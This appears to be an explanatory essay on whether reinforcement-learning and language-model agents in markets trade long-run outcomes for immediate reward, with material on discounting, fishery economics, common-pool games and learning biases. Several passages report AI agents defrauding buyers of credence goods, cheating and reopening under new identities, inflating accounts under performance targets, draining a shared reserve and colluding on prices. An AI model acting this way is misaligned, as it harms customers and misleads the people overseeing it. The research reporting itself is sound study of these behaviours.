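# Do learning agents in markets sacrifice the long run for immediate reward?

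## What does it mean for a learning agent to sacrifice the future?

A learning agent is a system that chooses actions and whose behaviour has been shaped by reward or feedback. In markets, such agents set prices, trade assets and rank products, and in simulations they now run small businesses. Some learn by trial and error from a numerical score. Others are large language models that use tools and messages to act over many steps. Researchers in economics and computer science want to know whether either kind takes immediate gains that damage later outcomes, as a pricing program does when it overcharges a loyal customer who then leaves for good.

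### Reward and the weight of later rewards

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that acts in a series of steps. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward, a number such as the profit on a sale. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy.

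The agent tries to maximize a weighted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the agent is myopic, and only the next reward matters. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. How long this is in time depends on how often the agent acts. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is less than two hours for a program that changes its prices every minute and more than three months for one that changes them daily.

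A discount factor γ below 1 keeps an endless sum of rewards finite, but designers may also choose a low γ because distant returns are noisy. According to the tutorial *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they often shorten the horizon to make learning more stable, which biases the objective. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls the resulting tilt towards early rewards "discounting bias" and notes that a task of fixed length needs no discount factor. A short horizon in a trading program may therefore reflect engineering convenience rather than a judgment about how much later rewards should count.

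Raising γ also doesn't always push the choice in one direction. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of a path with rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The path's value is 50γ − 50γ², which is zero when γ is 0 or 1 and highest when γ is 0.5. The agent avoids the path when γ is very low or very high but takes it at values in between, because it then counts the gain but gives too little weight to the later loss.

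### A choice between 10 now and 6 in every period

Suppose a seller can cheat a customer for a profit of 10 and earn nothing afterwards, or trade honestly for 6 in every period. With a discount factor of γ, honest trade is worth 6 + 6γ + 6γ² + … = 6/(1−γ), which exceeds 10 when γ is above 0.4. A discount factor of 0.4 corresponds to an effective horizon of less than two steps, so an agent that cheats here is either very impatient or not really facing this choice.

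Cheating often does not sacrifice the future, because the seller can start again under a new identity. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) applies an old economic explanation of honest dealing (Klein and Leffler, 1981; Shapiro, 1983) to AI sellers that can drop one online identity and open another. If the seller in the example can return under a new name after sitting out one period, instead of earning nothing after it cheats, cheating pays 10 every second period, and honesty is more profitable only when γ exceeds two thirds. If the seller can return at once, cheating pays 10 in every period against 6 for honesty, so cheating is more profitable however patient the seller is.

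In the model of Gatta and colleagues, a good reputation gives a seller more to lose by cheating but also raises the immediate gain from it. An honest seller earns a fee f on each unit of business v, while a cheat keeps a larger share θ but pays a fixed cost κ to start again. Leaving aside effort and deposits, the immediate advantage of cheating is (θ − f)v − κ, which grows with the volume of business a seller's reputation brings in.

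An agent that knew all these numbers could simply do the sum. A learning agent has to discover them. Q-learning, a widely used trial-and-error method, keeps an estimate called Q for each action in each state: the discounted reward to expect from taking that action now and acting as well as possible from then on. After each step the agent corrects the estimate for the action it has just taken:

Q ← Q + α[r + γ max Q′ − Q]

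Here r is the reward the agent just received. Q′ stands for the agent's estimates in the state it has now reached, and max Q′, the highest of them, is its current estimate of the value of all future rewards. The discount factor γ reduces that estimate because it lies one step away. The sum r + γ max Q′ is a new estimate of the action's value, and subtracting the old Q gives the error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update.

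Suppose the seller has γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and both estimates start at zero. The true values are 60 for honesty and 10 for cheating. One honest sale raises the estimate for honesty to 3, and one fraud raises the estimate for cheating to 5, so cheating now looks better. If the agent keeps cheating over many training runs, the estimate for cheating climbs towards 10, while the estimate for honesty stays at 3 until the agent tries honesty again. Two more honest sales raise that estimate to 9 and then 12, above the estimate for cheating, and further ones move it towards 60. An agent that stopped experimenting too early would keep cheating even though its discount factor is far above 0.4.

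### When the goal is a sentence

A language-model agent receives its goal in words, without a discount factor. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee trade in which six such agents run the farmers, roasters and retailers. Each agent tries to maximise its own net income over 90 simulated days.

Developers do use reinforcement learning to train these models, but over the length of a response. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain how the terms apply in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The policy is the model itself, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next fragment of text, and the reward typically comes once, at the end of the response. Developers commonly set γ to 1 because every response has a finite length. The score at the end then counts in full for the choices at the beginning. This does not make the model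 patient about business, because what a customer does next month falls outside the response and affects training only if the score happens to reflect it.

Researchers therefore have to infer a language model's time preference from its behaviour. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) offers the model pairs of options that differ in reward and delay, then fits a discount function to its choices. The best-fitting curve may not have the shape familiar from human studies, and it may change with context. Even if the curve is stable, a model that answers questions about money patiently may not be patient when it runs a shop for 90 days.

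### What counts as a sacrifice, and whose future

In the strict sense, an agent sacrifices the long run when it takes an immediate gain even though a feasible alternative was better over the long run. A bad outcome does not by itself show that this happened. A shop can fail because demand collapsed, and the owner of a renewable resource can sometimes earn the most by depleting it.

Researchers have to show that a better long-run outcome was feasible before they can conclude that agents sacrificed the future. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a language model draw on a shared reserve of renewable energy, each instructed to keep its own electricity supply going. When energy was scarce, the reserve ran down. The researchers calculated that a single planner, with the same actions and under the same physical rules, could have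 kept the reserve at or above the level at which it renews fastest. Without that calculation, they could not have ruled out that demand was too high for anyone to meet.

Judging whether a learning agent sacrifices the future requires a measure of long-run performance that doesn't depend on the agent's own discount factor, γ. A seller with γ = 0.3 who cheats is maximising its discounted reward, so by that measure it gives up nothing. One such independent measure is total profit over the years that the owner of the business cares about.

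Whether an agent sacrifices the future also depends on whose profit or welfare is counted. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models both sold and bought credence goods, services such as car repair in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Over repeated rounds, the sellers got away with widespread fraud because the buyers seemed to look mostly at prices. Like the seller who can return at once under a new name, a seller who loses no customers by cheating sacrifices none of its own future profit, but its customers bear the loss in round after round.

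Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, argue that a robust reputation system would align the two interests, because the lasting benefits of good standing would outweigh the gains from deceit. That works for harm that customers can detect and punish, but it does not stop sellers from learning to keep prices high together. These sellers may profit for years at buyers' expense, so their behaviour can serve their own long-run interests and still harm the market.

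### Five causes of long-run damage

| Cause | Market example | Change that should reduce the damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discounting | A seller with γ = 0.3 cheats a customer who would have returned for years | Raise the discount factor or lengthen the stated horizon |
| Externality: a cost that falls on someone else | A trading program sells quickly in a thin market, and other holders bear the fall in price | Charge the agent for the losses of others |
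| Short-term proxy: a measurable stand-in for the real aim | A shop's ranking system, with clicks as its reward, promotes goods that buyers send back | Reward the outcome that the shop wants |
| Learning error | A pricing program drops a low price before customers have had time to come back | Give it more experience or better estimates |
| Known end date | A seller trades honestly for 89 days of a 90-day test and keeps the money on the last | Hide the end date or make it random |

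Outcomes alone rarely show which of these causes is responsible. In the energy experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how purely self-interested users would behave at different discount factors (γ). At γ = 0.95 such users preserved the reserve, so the harm each did to the others did not by itself force the depletion. The language models behaved more like the calculated users with a γ of about 0.90 to 0.92. This similarity is suggestive, but the researchers decline to call it an internal discount factor. Limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve renews or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same behavior.

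Changing one condition at a time gives better evidence. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), language models run a simulated company and try to maximise its cash. When the researchers cut the simulation from the usual 500 days to 50, every model they evaluated still finished below its starting balance. Impatience should do little harm on a short task, so weak management is the more likely explanation, unless 50 days is too short for any spending in that company to pay back. Weak management could also explain the low survival rate in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), where the firm survived the full 132 months in only 16% of runs across eleven models, and larger models did not reliably do better.

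An agent that pursues a proxy shows a different pattern, in which the measured number improves but the thing it stood for does not. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its object once someone makes it a target. Sugiura and colleagues test for this directly by putting their agents under pressure to meet performance targets and checking whether they inflate their accounts. A longer horizon would not fix this problem, since the agent would collect the false score for longer.

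The end date can make even a perfectly patient agent cheat. With γ = 1 and 90 days to trade, the seller in the example earns 540 by staying honest throughout and 544 by cheating on the last day. If the other side can reason too, cooperation may also fail on earlier days. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives a short proof for a game in which players can give up some of their own payoff to help one another. A self-interested player refuses to help in the final round because nothing can be gained in return. Helping in the round before can't change that refusal, so it is pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

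Language models follow this logic very unevenly. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 of them in ten-round games with a known end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten, much like the seller who waits for the last day. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in the final round, while people in comparable experiments did so 10 to 20% of the time. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. That fits reasoning back from the last round to the first, but a model that refuses to cooperate whether or not it knows when the game ends would play the same way.

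If a game continues with probability p after each round, an agent that does not discount future rewards should value them as an agent with a discount factor of p would in a game that never ends. An agent that cheats only because it knows when the game will end should therefore cheat less when the end is random and p is high. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when given a probability of continuing than when given a fixed number of rounds. However, it seemed to react to the general description of the game and did not reason back from the last round.

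Such tests depend on what the players know. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared models with the prediction that nobody ever cooperates, which applies to a game whose last round is common knowledge. But the prompts showed only the current round number and didn't indicate when the game would end. The corrected version drops the comparison because conditional cooperation can be a sound strategy for players who expect the game to continue.

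## When is using up a resource the profit-maximising plan?

An owner who knows exactly how a fish stock grows, has no rivals and can keep fishing forever may still earn the most by catching every fish at once. Economists worked out the conditions for this decades before anyone put learning agents into markets. The conditions apply to any agent that draws on a renewable resource, such as a fishery, an energy reserve or, more loosely, the goodwill of a shop's regular customers.

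### How much an owner keeps when fishing costs nothing

The standard account of a renewable stock, the Gordon–Schaefer model, dates from 1954. In the short history that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give, Schaefer supplied the biology and Gordon the economics of a fishery that nobody owns. A year later Scott analysed the simpler case of a sole owner. In Schaefer's part of the model, a stock of x fish adds

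G(x) = rx(1 − x/K)

fish in a year. K is the carrying capacity, the size at which the population stops growing, and r is the growth rate of a population too small for crowding to matter. With r = 0.1 and K = 1,000, a stock of 100 adds 9 fish a year, a stock of 500 adds 25, and a stock of 900 adds 9 again. Growth peaks at half the carrying capacity, so 25 fish is the largest catch the owner can take every year for ever.

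Suppose that each fish sells for 1 and that catching it costs nothing. At the start of each year the owner decides how many fish, x, to leave in the water. Leaving one more means giving up 1 now. Next year there will be 1 + G′(x) more fish, where G′(x) is the extra growth that the extra fish brings, and they are worth γ(1 + G′(x)) today. The owner should therefore keep adding to the stock until the two are equal:

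1 + G′(x) = 1/γ

For logistic growth, G′(x) is r(1 − 2x/K), which gives x = (K/2)[1 − (1/γ − 1)/r]. The table shows results from this formula for an owner who starts with a full stock of 1,000.

| Discount factor γ | Stock the owner keeps | Yearly catch afterwards | Value of this plan | Value of keeping 500 instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | about 450 | 24.7 | 3,000 | 2,975 |
| 0.95 | about 237 | 18.1 | 1,107 | 975 |
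| 0.90 | none | 0 | 1,000 | 725 |

At γ = 0.95, the plan with the largest permanent catch is worth less than selling all 1,000 fish on the first day. The best plan is for the owner to sell about three quarters of the stock and live off the rest.

At a discount factor of γ = 0.90, the profit-maximising plan is to harvest the entire stock. The owner requires a return of 1/γ − 1, or about 11% a year, but the population grows by at most 10% a year, and only when it is very small. Keeping some of the stock is worthwhile only if γ is above 1/(1 + r), where r is the maximum growth rate. That threshold is 0.909 here. An owner with γ = 0.90 has an effective horizon of ten years, which few people would call myopic.

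Whether that counts as a sacrifice depends on where the discount factor of 0.90 came from. If the owner can earn 11% a year elsewhere, selling the fish and investing the money leaves the owner richer at every later date. If an engineer chose 0.90 because it made training more stable, and the owner can earn only 2% elsewhere, selling the fish brings in 1,000 from a fishery that was worth 1,800 to the owner.

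### Clark's extinction result and the cost of the last fish

In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, Colin Clark (1973) showed that a private owner who maximises the present value of profits may still drive a species to extinction. The paper brought this conclusion to a wide audience. Many people had previously blamed over-fishing on the lack of ownership.

In a second 1973 article, quoted in Struben's *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*, Clark put the threshold at a discount rate of twice the population's maximum reproductive potential. The discount rate is the required return, 1/γ − 1, and the reproductive potential corresponds to r. Clark's example was the blue whale. In Struben's version, the whale's reproductive potential is about 10% a year, so an owner who required a return of more than 20% would hunt it to extinction.

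That threshold is twice the one for costless fishing because catching fish costs money. Fish are usually harder to find when there are few of them, so a fish left in the water makes next year's catch cheaper as well as breeding. Breeding yields a return of at most r. If the owner can still catch the last fish at a profit, and costs climb more steeply as fish become scarcer, the saving on costs adds at most about another r. A required return above 2r exceeds the two combined, so using up the stock is the most profitable plan whatever the exact costs are. If the required return is between r and 2r, the most profitable plan depends on the costs.

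The proviso about the last animals matters a great deal. Suppose a fish still sells for 1 but costs 200/x to catch when x fish remain. That is 0.20 at a stock of 1,000, 0.50 at 400 and 1 at 200. No owner, however impatient, would fish below 200. Writing c(x) for the cost, the rule for the stock to keep becomes

1 − c(x) = γ(1 + G′(x))(1 − c(x + G(x)))

so the owner now compares profits on fish rather than numbers of fish. With γ = 0.90 the solution is about 353 fish, where the same owner would have kept none if fishing were free. With γ = 0.99 it is about 563, which is more than the 500 at which the stock grows fastest. A patient owner with costs like these has a commercial reason to keep the sea fuller than a biologist aiming for the largest catch would.

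Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, used this point against Smith's earlier argument that an owner would do best to exterminate any species that grows slowly enough. In Smith's model, a small enough crew could always fish at a profit, however few fish were left. Sinn instead used Gordon's assumption that the catch per worker doesn't fall as more workers join, but does fall to zero as the stock does. Under that assumption, extinction was never optimal, even for a species that hardly grows.

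The right assumption depends on the species. Sinn grants that Gordon's assumption fits fish scattered over an ocean better than it fits the Peruvian anchovy, which gathers in shoals and so may stay easy to catch until none are left.

The initial size of the stock can matter too. In the examples so far, the thousandth fish sold in a year earns as much as the first. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, drop that assumption and let net benefits vary non-linearly with the size of the harvest. An interest rate above the species' growth potential then makes extinction optimal only when the initial stock is small. If two owners have the same γ and the same species, the one with the larger initial stock could therefore be right to conserve it, and the one with the smaller stock right to harvest it to extinction.

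### The time-step trap

All these results compare γ with growth over one step, and so far a step has been a year. A learning agent may act every day or every minute. If its designer shortens the step without changing γ, the agent's horizon becomes shorter in calendar time. Growth per step also shrinks, while the required return per step stays the same.

The next table returns to costless fishing with 10% growth a year, spread evenly over the steps, and holds γ at 0.99.

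| Length of a step | Growth rate per step | γ below which the owner sells everything | Stock kept at γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year | 0.1 | 0.909 | about 450 |
| Quarter | 0.025 | 0.976 | about 298 |
| Month | 0.0083 | 0.9917 | none |
| Day | 0.00027 | 0.99973 | none |

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per day, a fish a year from now counts for about 2.5% of a fish today. Hardly any renewable resource grows fast enough to make up for that. At γ = 0.95, even an owner who decides every six months sells everything.

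To preserve the preferences of an owner with a yearly discount factor γ, the designer can give an agent that acts n times a year a discount factor of γ^(1/n). A yearly 0.95 becomes about 0.99986 per day, and a yearly 0.99 becomes about 0.99997. The length of the step should then have little effect on the stock the agent keeps.

An agent that strips a resource with γ = 0.99 per day may have learned its task perfectly, though its behaviour is easy to mistake for a failure of learning. If so, more training would only make it strip the resource more reliably.

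### Rivals who are patient and still take too much

Gordon's half of the model concerns open access, where anyone may fish. A boat that leaves a fish in the water mostly leaves it for other boats to catch. With costs of 200/x, fishing therefore continues until the stock has fallen to about 200, where the revenue from a catch just covers its cost, and the profit that an owner could have earned disappears. The fleet behaves like a single owner with γ = 0, even if every captain cares about future income. The cause is an externality, since each boat's catch raises the other boats' costs.

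Open access can also wipe out a species whose last members are not worth catching. Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, argues that the outcome depends on the smallest population that can survive and the smallest that anyone can exploit at a profit. If the fish in the example could not recover from a stock below 250, they would die out even though boats stopped fishing at 200.

Between the sole owner and the open sea lies the case of a few users who all know that their own catch affects the future. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modelled two countries that share one stock, an example of a common-pool resource: many can draw on it, and each withdrawal leaves less for the rest. Whatever the countries leave behind grows into the next period's stock by the rule

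next stock = (what is left)^a

with a between 0 and 1. Each country's payoff in a period is the logarithm of its catch, so an extra tonne means more to a country that is catching little. At a = 0.5 an untouched stock settles at 1, and a remainder of 0.25 grows back to 0.5.

With these assumptions the problem has an exact solution. Each country weighs a larger catch now against a smaller stock later, and catches (1 − aγ)/(aγ) units for every unit left in the water. At a = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, that is about 1.1 units. A single owner follows the same rule, so one unit in 2.1 stays in the water, or 47.5% of the stock. Two countries that manage the stock jointly leave the same share. When they compete, each takes 1.1 units for every unit left, so one unit in 3.2 remains, or about 31%.

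*Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand* (Masoudi and Santugini, 2014) shows that joint owners together take a share 1 − aγ of the stock, while two rivals take (1 − aγ)/(2 − aγ) each. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (Valcarcel Macua, Zazo and Zazo, 2018) shows that with N rivals, each takes (1 − aγ)/(aγ + N(1 − aγ)). These formulas give the shares of the stock left in the water at a = 0.5.

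| Users | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.95 | γ approaching 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One owner, or several acting jointly | 25% | 47.5% | 50% |
| Two rivals | 14% | 31% | 33% |
| Four rivals | 8% | 18% | 20% |
| Ten rivals | 3% | 8% | 9% |

Patience raises the share of the stock left in every row, but it doesn't close the gap between rows. Ten almost perfectly patient rivals leave a smaller share than one owner with γ = 0.5, whose effective horizon is two steps. Competition also reduces the rivals' own catch. With γ = 0.95, once the stock has settled, each of two rivals catches about 14% less per period than it would under joint management.

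Rivalry also reverses how a country responds when it expects another to want more of the resource later. In Masoudi and Santugini's model, each country's demand for fish can grow over time. If two countries manage the fishery jointly and expect either one to want more fish later, both catch less now to save for it. If they are rivals, a country that expects the other to want more fish later catches more now, because it expects less to remain.

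The fish war model rules out extinction by construction. Payoffs are logarithmic, so a catch of zero is worth minus infinity and no country ever takes the last fish. The growth rule also lets a remainder of 0.0001 recover to 0.01 in a single period. The model is good evidence that rivalry leads to over-use, but it can't show whether rivalry destroys a resource. The growth of small stocks and the cost of the last catch matter for that question, as they did for the sole owner.

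### When rivals hold back

The fish-war figures describe one equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. In this equilibrium, each country looks only at the current stock and always takes the same share of it. Games of this kind also have other equilibria.

*The Tragedy of the Commons?* (Dutta and Sundaram, 1993) studies all the equilibria in which players respond to the current stock and ignore how it came about. These need not lead to over-use, and in one example the players even use the resource too little. Players can show restraint without any memory of past play if each expects the others to grab whatever they can once the stock drops below some level, because then none of them wants to push it there. The paper also proves that the payoffs in such equilibria always fall short of the best that the players could achieve together, so a full stock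 may result from the players' fear of each other rather than from good management.

*Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* shows that a similar model with a sufficiently productive resource has infinitely many memoryless equilibria, all of which end in over-use. Some of them first keep the stock close to its efficient level for an arbitrarily long time, so an experimenter who watches such a group for a limited period could easily mistake a long delay for lasting restraint. With enough players, exploiting the resource as fast as possible is also an equilibrium.

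Players who remember earlier rounds can do better. The folk theorem, a family of results on repeated games, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain mutually beneficial behaviour by threatening to punish anyone who departs from it. A fishery isn't strictly a repeated game, because the stock changes between rounds, but *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* recounts that Dutta extended the result to games with this kind of change in 1995.

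Cave (1987) had already applied the idea to the fish war in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*. The two countries agree to fish as joint owners would. If either takes more, both go back to the memoryless equilibrium. That threat is credible because neither country gains by fishing less once the other has returned to its equilibrium strategy.

The payoffs determine how much patience this takes. Suppose that a = 0.5, that the countries split the joint catch equally and that the collapse is permanent. At γ = 0.95, a country that cheats gains about 0.11 in units of the logarithmic payoff, after allowing for the smaller stock it leaves itself, but loses about 2.1 because cooperation ends. The agreement therefore holds, as it does for any γ above about 0.55. With the same fish and the same payoffs, two countries with γ = 0.95 can leave either 31% or 47.5% of the stock, depending on whether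 each reacts to what the other did before.

Such agreements are more fragile than they look from the arithmetic. After a breach, both countries would gain by forgiving it and starting again, and a country that expects forgiveness has less reason not to cheat. Cave therefore also studies which agreements survive when the countries can renegotiate. The paper concludes that threats can make everyone better off, but that repeated or severe breaches limit how much the countries can cooperate afterwards.

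The players must also be able to tell when somebody has cheated. In the fish war, each country can work out the other's catch from the size of the stock. When there are many users, or the stock rises and falls by chance, it is hard to tell a bad year from a neighbour taking too much. A learning agent may also lack the information it needs to retaliate. In the energy-reserve experiment of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the language models saw the current state of the reserve but had no record of one another's withdrawals. Agents that do have the memory and patience to enforce restraint may use them to restrain competition, as when sellers punish a rival for cutting its price.

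## Does learning by trial and error add short-sightedness of its own?

In the fishery models, everyone knows how the stock grows and how much today's catch will reduce later rewards. A learning agent has to discover this from its own results, and it can end up acting more short-sightedly than its discount factor γ implies. Some learning methods use only the immediate result, while others include later results but fail to connect a late loss with its cause. Designers may also shorten the horizon because they have too little data for a long one, and an agent may give up on a good option after a little bad luck.

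### Methods that look only at the immediate result

A bandit method, named after the slot machine, estimates the immediate reward of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Its update is that of Q-learning without the term for later rewards:

Q ← Q + α[r − Q]

If a bandit plays the seller who can cheat once for 10 or trade honestly for 6 in every period, its estimates for the two actions settle at 10 and 6, so it cheats. Honest trade is worth 600 to an owner with γ = 0.99, but the bandit estimates only the immediate rewards. More data makes those estimates more precise but doesn't change the choice.

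Bandits suit problems where one choice doesn't affect the next, such as choosing which of two adverts to show a stranger. A designer who uses a bandit to set prices for returning customers has in effect chosen γ = 0, perhaps without noticing.

### Losses that arrive late

Q-learning counts later rewards, but its basic form passes information about them back only one step at a time. Suppose an overcharged customer leaves ten steps later, and the agent can tell the steps in between apart. The first time this happens, the agent lowers its estimate only for the last step. The second time, it also lowers its estimate for the step before that. With a learning rate of 0.5 and γ = 1, it first lowers its estimate for the overcharge itself on the tenth occasion, by about 0.1% of the loss, and it takes 19 occasions to account for half the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, that takes nearly 100. The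 extra profit from the overcharge arrives at once, so the agent starts crediting the overcharge with it on the first occasion.

In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt (2023) review methods for linking actions to their long-term consequences. They note that feedback in most decision problems is noisy and late, and carries little information about causes.

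Experience doesn't help at all if the agent's state doesn't record the overcharge. Suppose a pricing program's state includes only its own stock and a rival's price. The next state is then the same whether the program overcharges a customer or treats one fairly, so the term γ max Q′ is the same for both actions, and their estimates differ only by the immediate profit. The program therefore overcharges whether γ is 0.99 or 0.

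### Short horizons for want of data

Errors add up over a long horizon. A program that overestimates its profit by 0.1 in every period overestimates the discounted total by 1 at γ = 0.9 and by 10 at γ = 0.99.

Jiang and colleagues studied the resulting trade-off in 2015. Their agent built a model of its environment from limited data and planned with one discount factor, and they judged the plan by a higher one. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recounts that intermediate factors gave the best plans, and that the best factor rose as the model became more accurate. A higher factor lengthens the planning horizon, so more plans could turn out to be optimal, and there are more chances for model errors to make a bad one look good. *POMRL* (2022) finds that prior knowledge lengthens the best horizon, as extra data does.

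When data are scarce, an owner whose discount factor is 0.99 may therefore earn more from an agent with γ = 0.9 than from one with γ = 0.99. This hardly sacrifices the long run, since the agent could not have found the better plan with the data it had. But the designer does sacrifice the long run by keeping the short horizon after the data have accumulated.

A short horizon may also do harm in only a few situations. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) points out that a task can need a high discount factor only because of a handful of states. A shop that sells mostly to passing trade might lose little from a short horizon except the business of its few regular customers.

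Training can also fail at long horizons. In *Reward Tweaking* (2020), a deep-learning controller stopped working once the discount factor γ exceeded 0.99, even though its task had a fixed end.

A low discount factor also gives an agent less reason to gather information, because doing so reduces reward now and increases it only later. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that values information in its own right with one that plans for reward alone. At γ = 0.9, both made about six observations on a simulated diagnosis task and performed alike. At γ = 0.99, the agent that valued information succeeded 7 percentage points more often on that task and 22 points more often on a bandit task.

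### The hot stove effect

Suppose a safe option always pays 1, while a risky one pays 1.5 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The risky option is better on average, at 1.2. A learner with a learning rate of 0.5 starts with correct estimates of both averages and always picks the option with the higher estimate. The first time the risky option pays nothing, its estimate halves to less than 0.75. That is below the safe option's 1, so the learner never tries the risky option again.

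A run of good luck beforehand would not have helped the learner, because the estimate can never rise above 1.5 and a single zero always cuts it to 0.75 or less. The first zero comes on the fifth try on average, and only about one learner in nine gets through ten tries without one. After its first zero, each learner gives up 0.2 per period, a sixth of what it could earn.

A learner that underrates an option stops choosing it, and so stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake. Denrell and March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Overrating an option doesn't cause the same problem, because the learner keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake.

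Occasional experiments don't help much. If the learner picks at random in one period out of ten, it tries the abandoned option about once every 20 periods. It needs at least one success to prefer that option again, which takes 25 periods or more on average, and it abandons the option again at the next zero, after about five periods. It therefore prefers the better option less than a fifth of the time.

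In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) prove a related result for ε-greedy, a standard bandit method that usually picks the option with the best average so far and experiments less and less often. When the method chooses between a certain payoff of 0 and a gamble that pays 1 or −1 with equal chances, its probability of choosing the certain payoff approaches one, although it isn't designed to avoid risk. If the gamble is better on average, the method eventually learns this because it weighs all past results equally and never completely stops experimenting, but in simulations the bias lasted a long time. Two corrections removed the bias in the cases they analysed: giving more weight to results from options the method was unlikely to pick, and adding a bonus to the estimates of options it had rarely tried.

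*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that the bias appears even if an agent only tries an option less often after a bad result, without abandoning it completely. The paper also cites evidence from people, including one study that uses the bias to explain executives' risk-taking and another that uses it to explain why people underestimate how far they can trust others.

This bias is caution rather than impatience, since both payoffs in the example arrive immediately. It leads to short-sighted choices when the patient option is the uncertain one, such as a low price meant to bring customers back. When the quick gain is the uncertain option, as with a fraud that buyers sometimes detect, the same bias can steer an agent away from it.

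### Investors that leave a sound fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, a working paper of the European Central Bank, show what this bias can do when many agents share it. In their game, 50 investors hold shares in a mutual fund, and 30 of them must decide whether to redeem now or stay. Redeeming pays 1. Staying pays 2θ if nobody redeems, where θ measures how well the fund's investments are doing. Each redemption forces the fund to sell assets at a loss, so if W investors redeem, those who stay receive

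2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

Whatever the others do, an agent does best by redeeming when θ is below 0.5 and by staying when it is above about 0.77. Between those values, everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both equilibria, though everyone staying pays more.

In one treatment, staying pays the amount in the formula for certain. In another, the fund pays the full 2 with probability θ and otherwise defaults and pays nothing. The average payoff is the same in both, so default risk should make no difference to investors who care only about average returns. Other treatments give investors a slightly inaccurate private signal of θ instead of its exact value, or vary how costly it is for the fund to sell assets.

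The Q-learning investors trained for 500,000 rounds in each of 25 runs, with a learning rate of 0.1, and experimented steadily less as training went on. Their update was the bandit formula, which has no term for future rewards. It doesn't need one here because each round is a separate game. Discounting the future therefore can't explain why an investor leaves a sound fund in this experiment.

| Payoff from staying | θ at which Q-learning investors switch from redeeming to staying |
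| --- | --- |
| Certain | about 0.56 |
| Nothing in a default | about 0.85 |
| 0.75 in a default, same average | about 0.65 |
| Nothing in a default, and the fund can run out of cash for redemptions | about 0.95 |

When payoffs were certain, the investors switched between redeeming and staying at the point where an investor should be indifferent if each of the others redeems with probability one half. With default risk, they redeemed even where staying was better whatever the others did. At θ = 0.8, for example, they took 1 each when they could all have stayed and earned 1.6 on average. Paying out something in a default, while keeping the average payoff the same, removed most of this shift toward redeeming. That is good evidence that the bad outcomes themselves led the investors to redeem.

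More training did not fix the problem. At θ = 0.8, investors first learned to stay but later drifted back to redeeming, and they did so sooner when the learning rate was higher. The hot stove effect may explain this drift. With a learning rate of 0.1, five defaults in a row cut an estimate of 1.6 to about 0.94, below the value of redeeming. The chance of five in a row is about 1 in 3,000, but it will happen in a long enough training run. Each investor that leaves also lowers the payoff for those that stay. The slowest learners were still in the fund when training ended, but Anand and colleagues expect slow learning only to delay the exit.

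Default risk hardly changed the choices of the language-model investors, which were copies of DeepSeek's R1. Their written reasoning showed that they compared average payoffs, and they worked out almost exactly how many others would have to redeem before leaving became the better choice. At θ = 0.6, they correctly put this number at 20. But between θ = 0.5 and 0.77, copies with identical instructions disagreed about whether that many would redeem, so some stayed while others left. Inaccurate private signals improved their coordination, because every copy then expected the others to redeem below some threshold. When the signals were less accurate, the Q-learning investors redeemed more than theory predicts.

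The comparison between the two kinds of investor isn't quite fair, because the language models read the payoff formula and the probability of default in their instructions, while the Q-learning investors had to infer both from results. Each language model also made only one decision and had no past losses to react to. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can calculate an average correctly when given the numbers, but not whether a language-model agent would stay in the fund right after three defaults.

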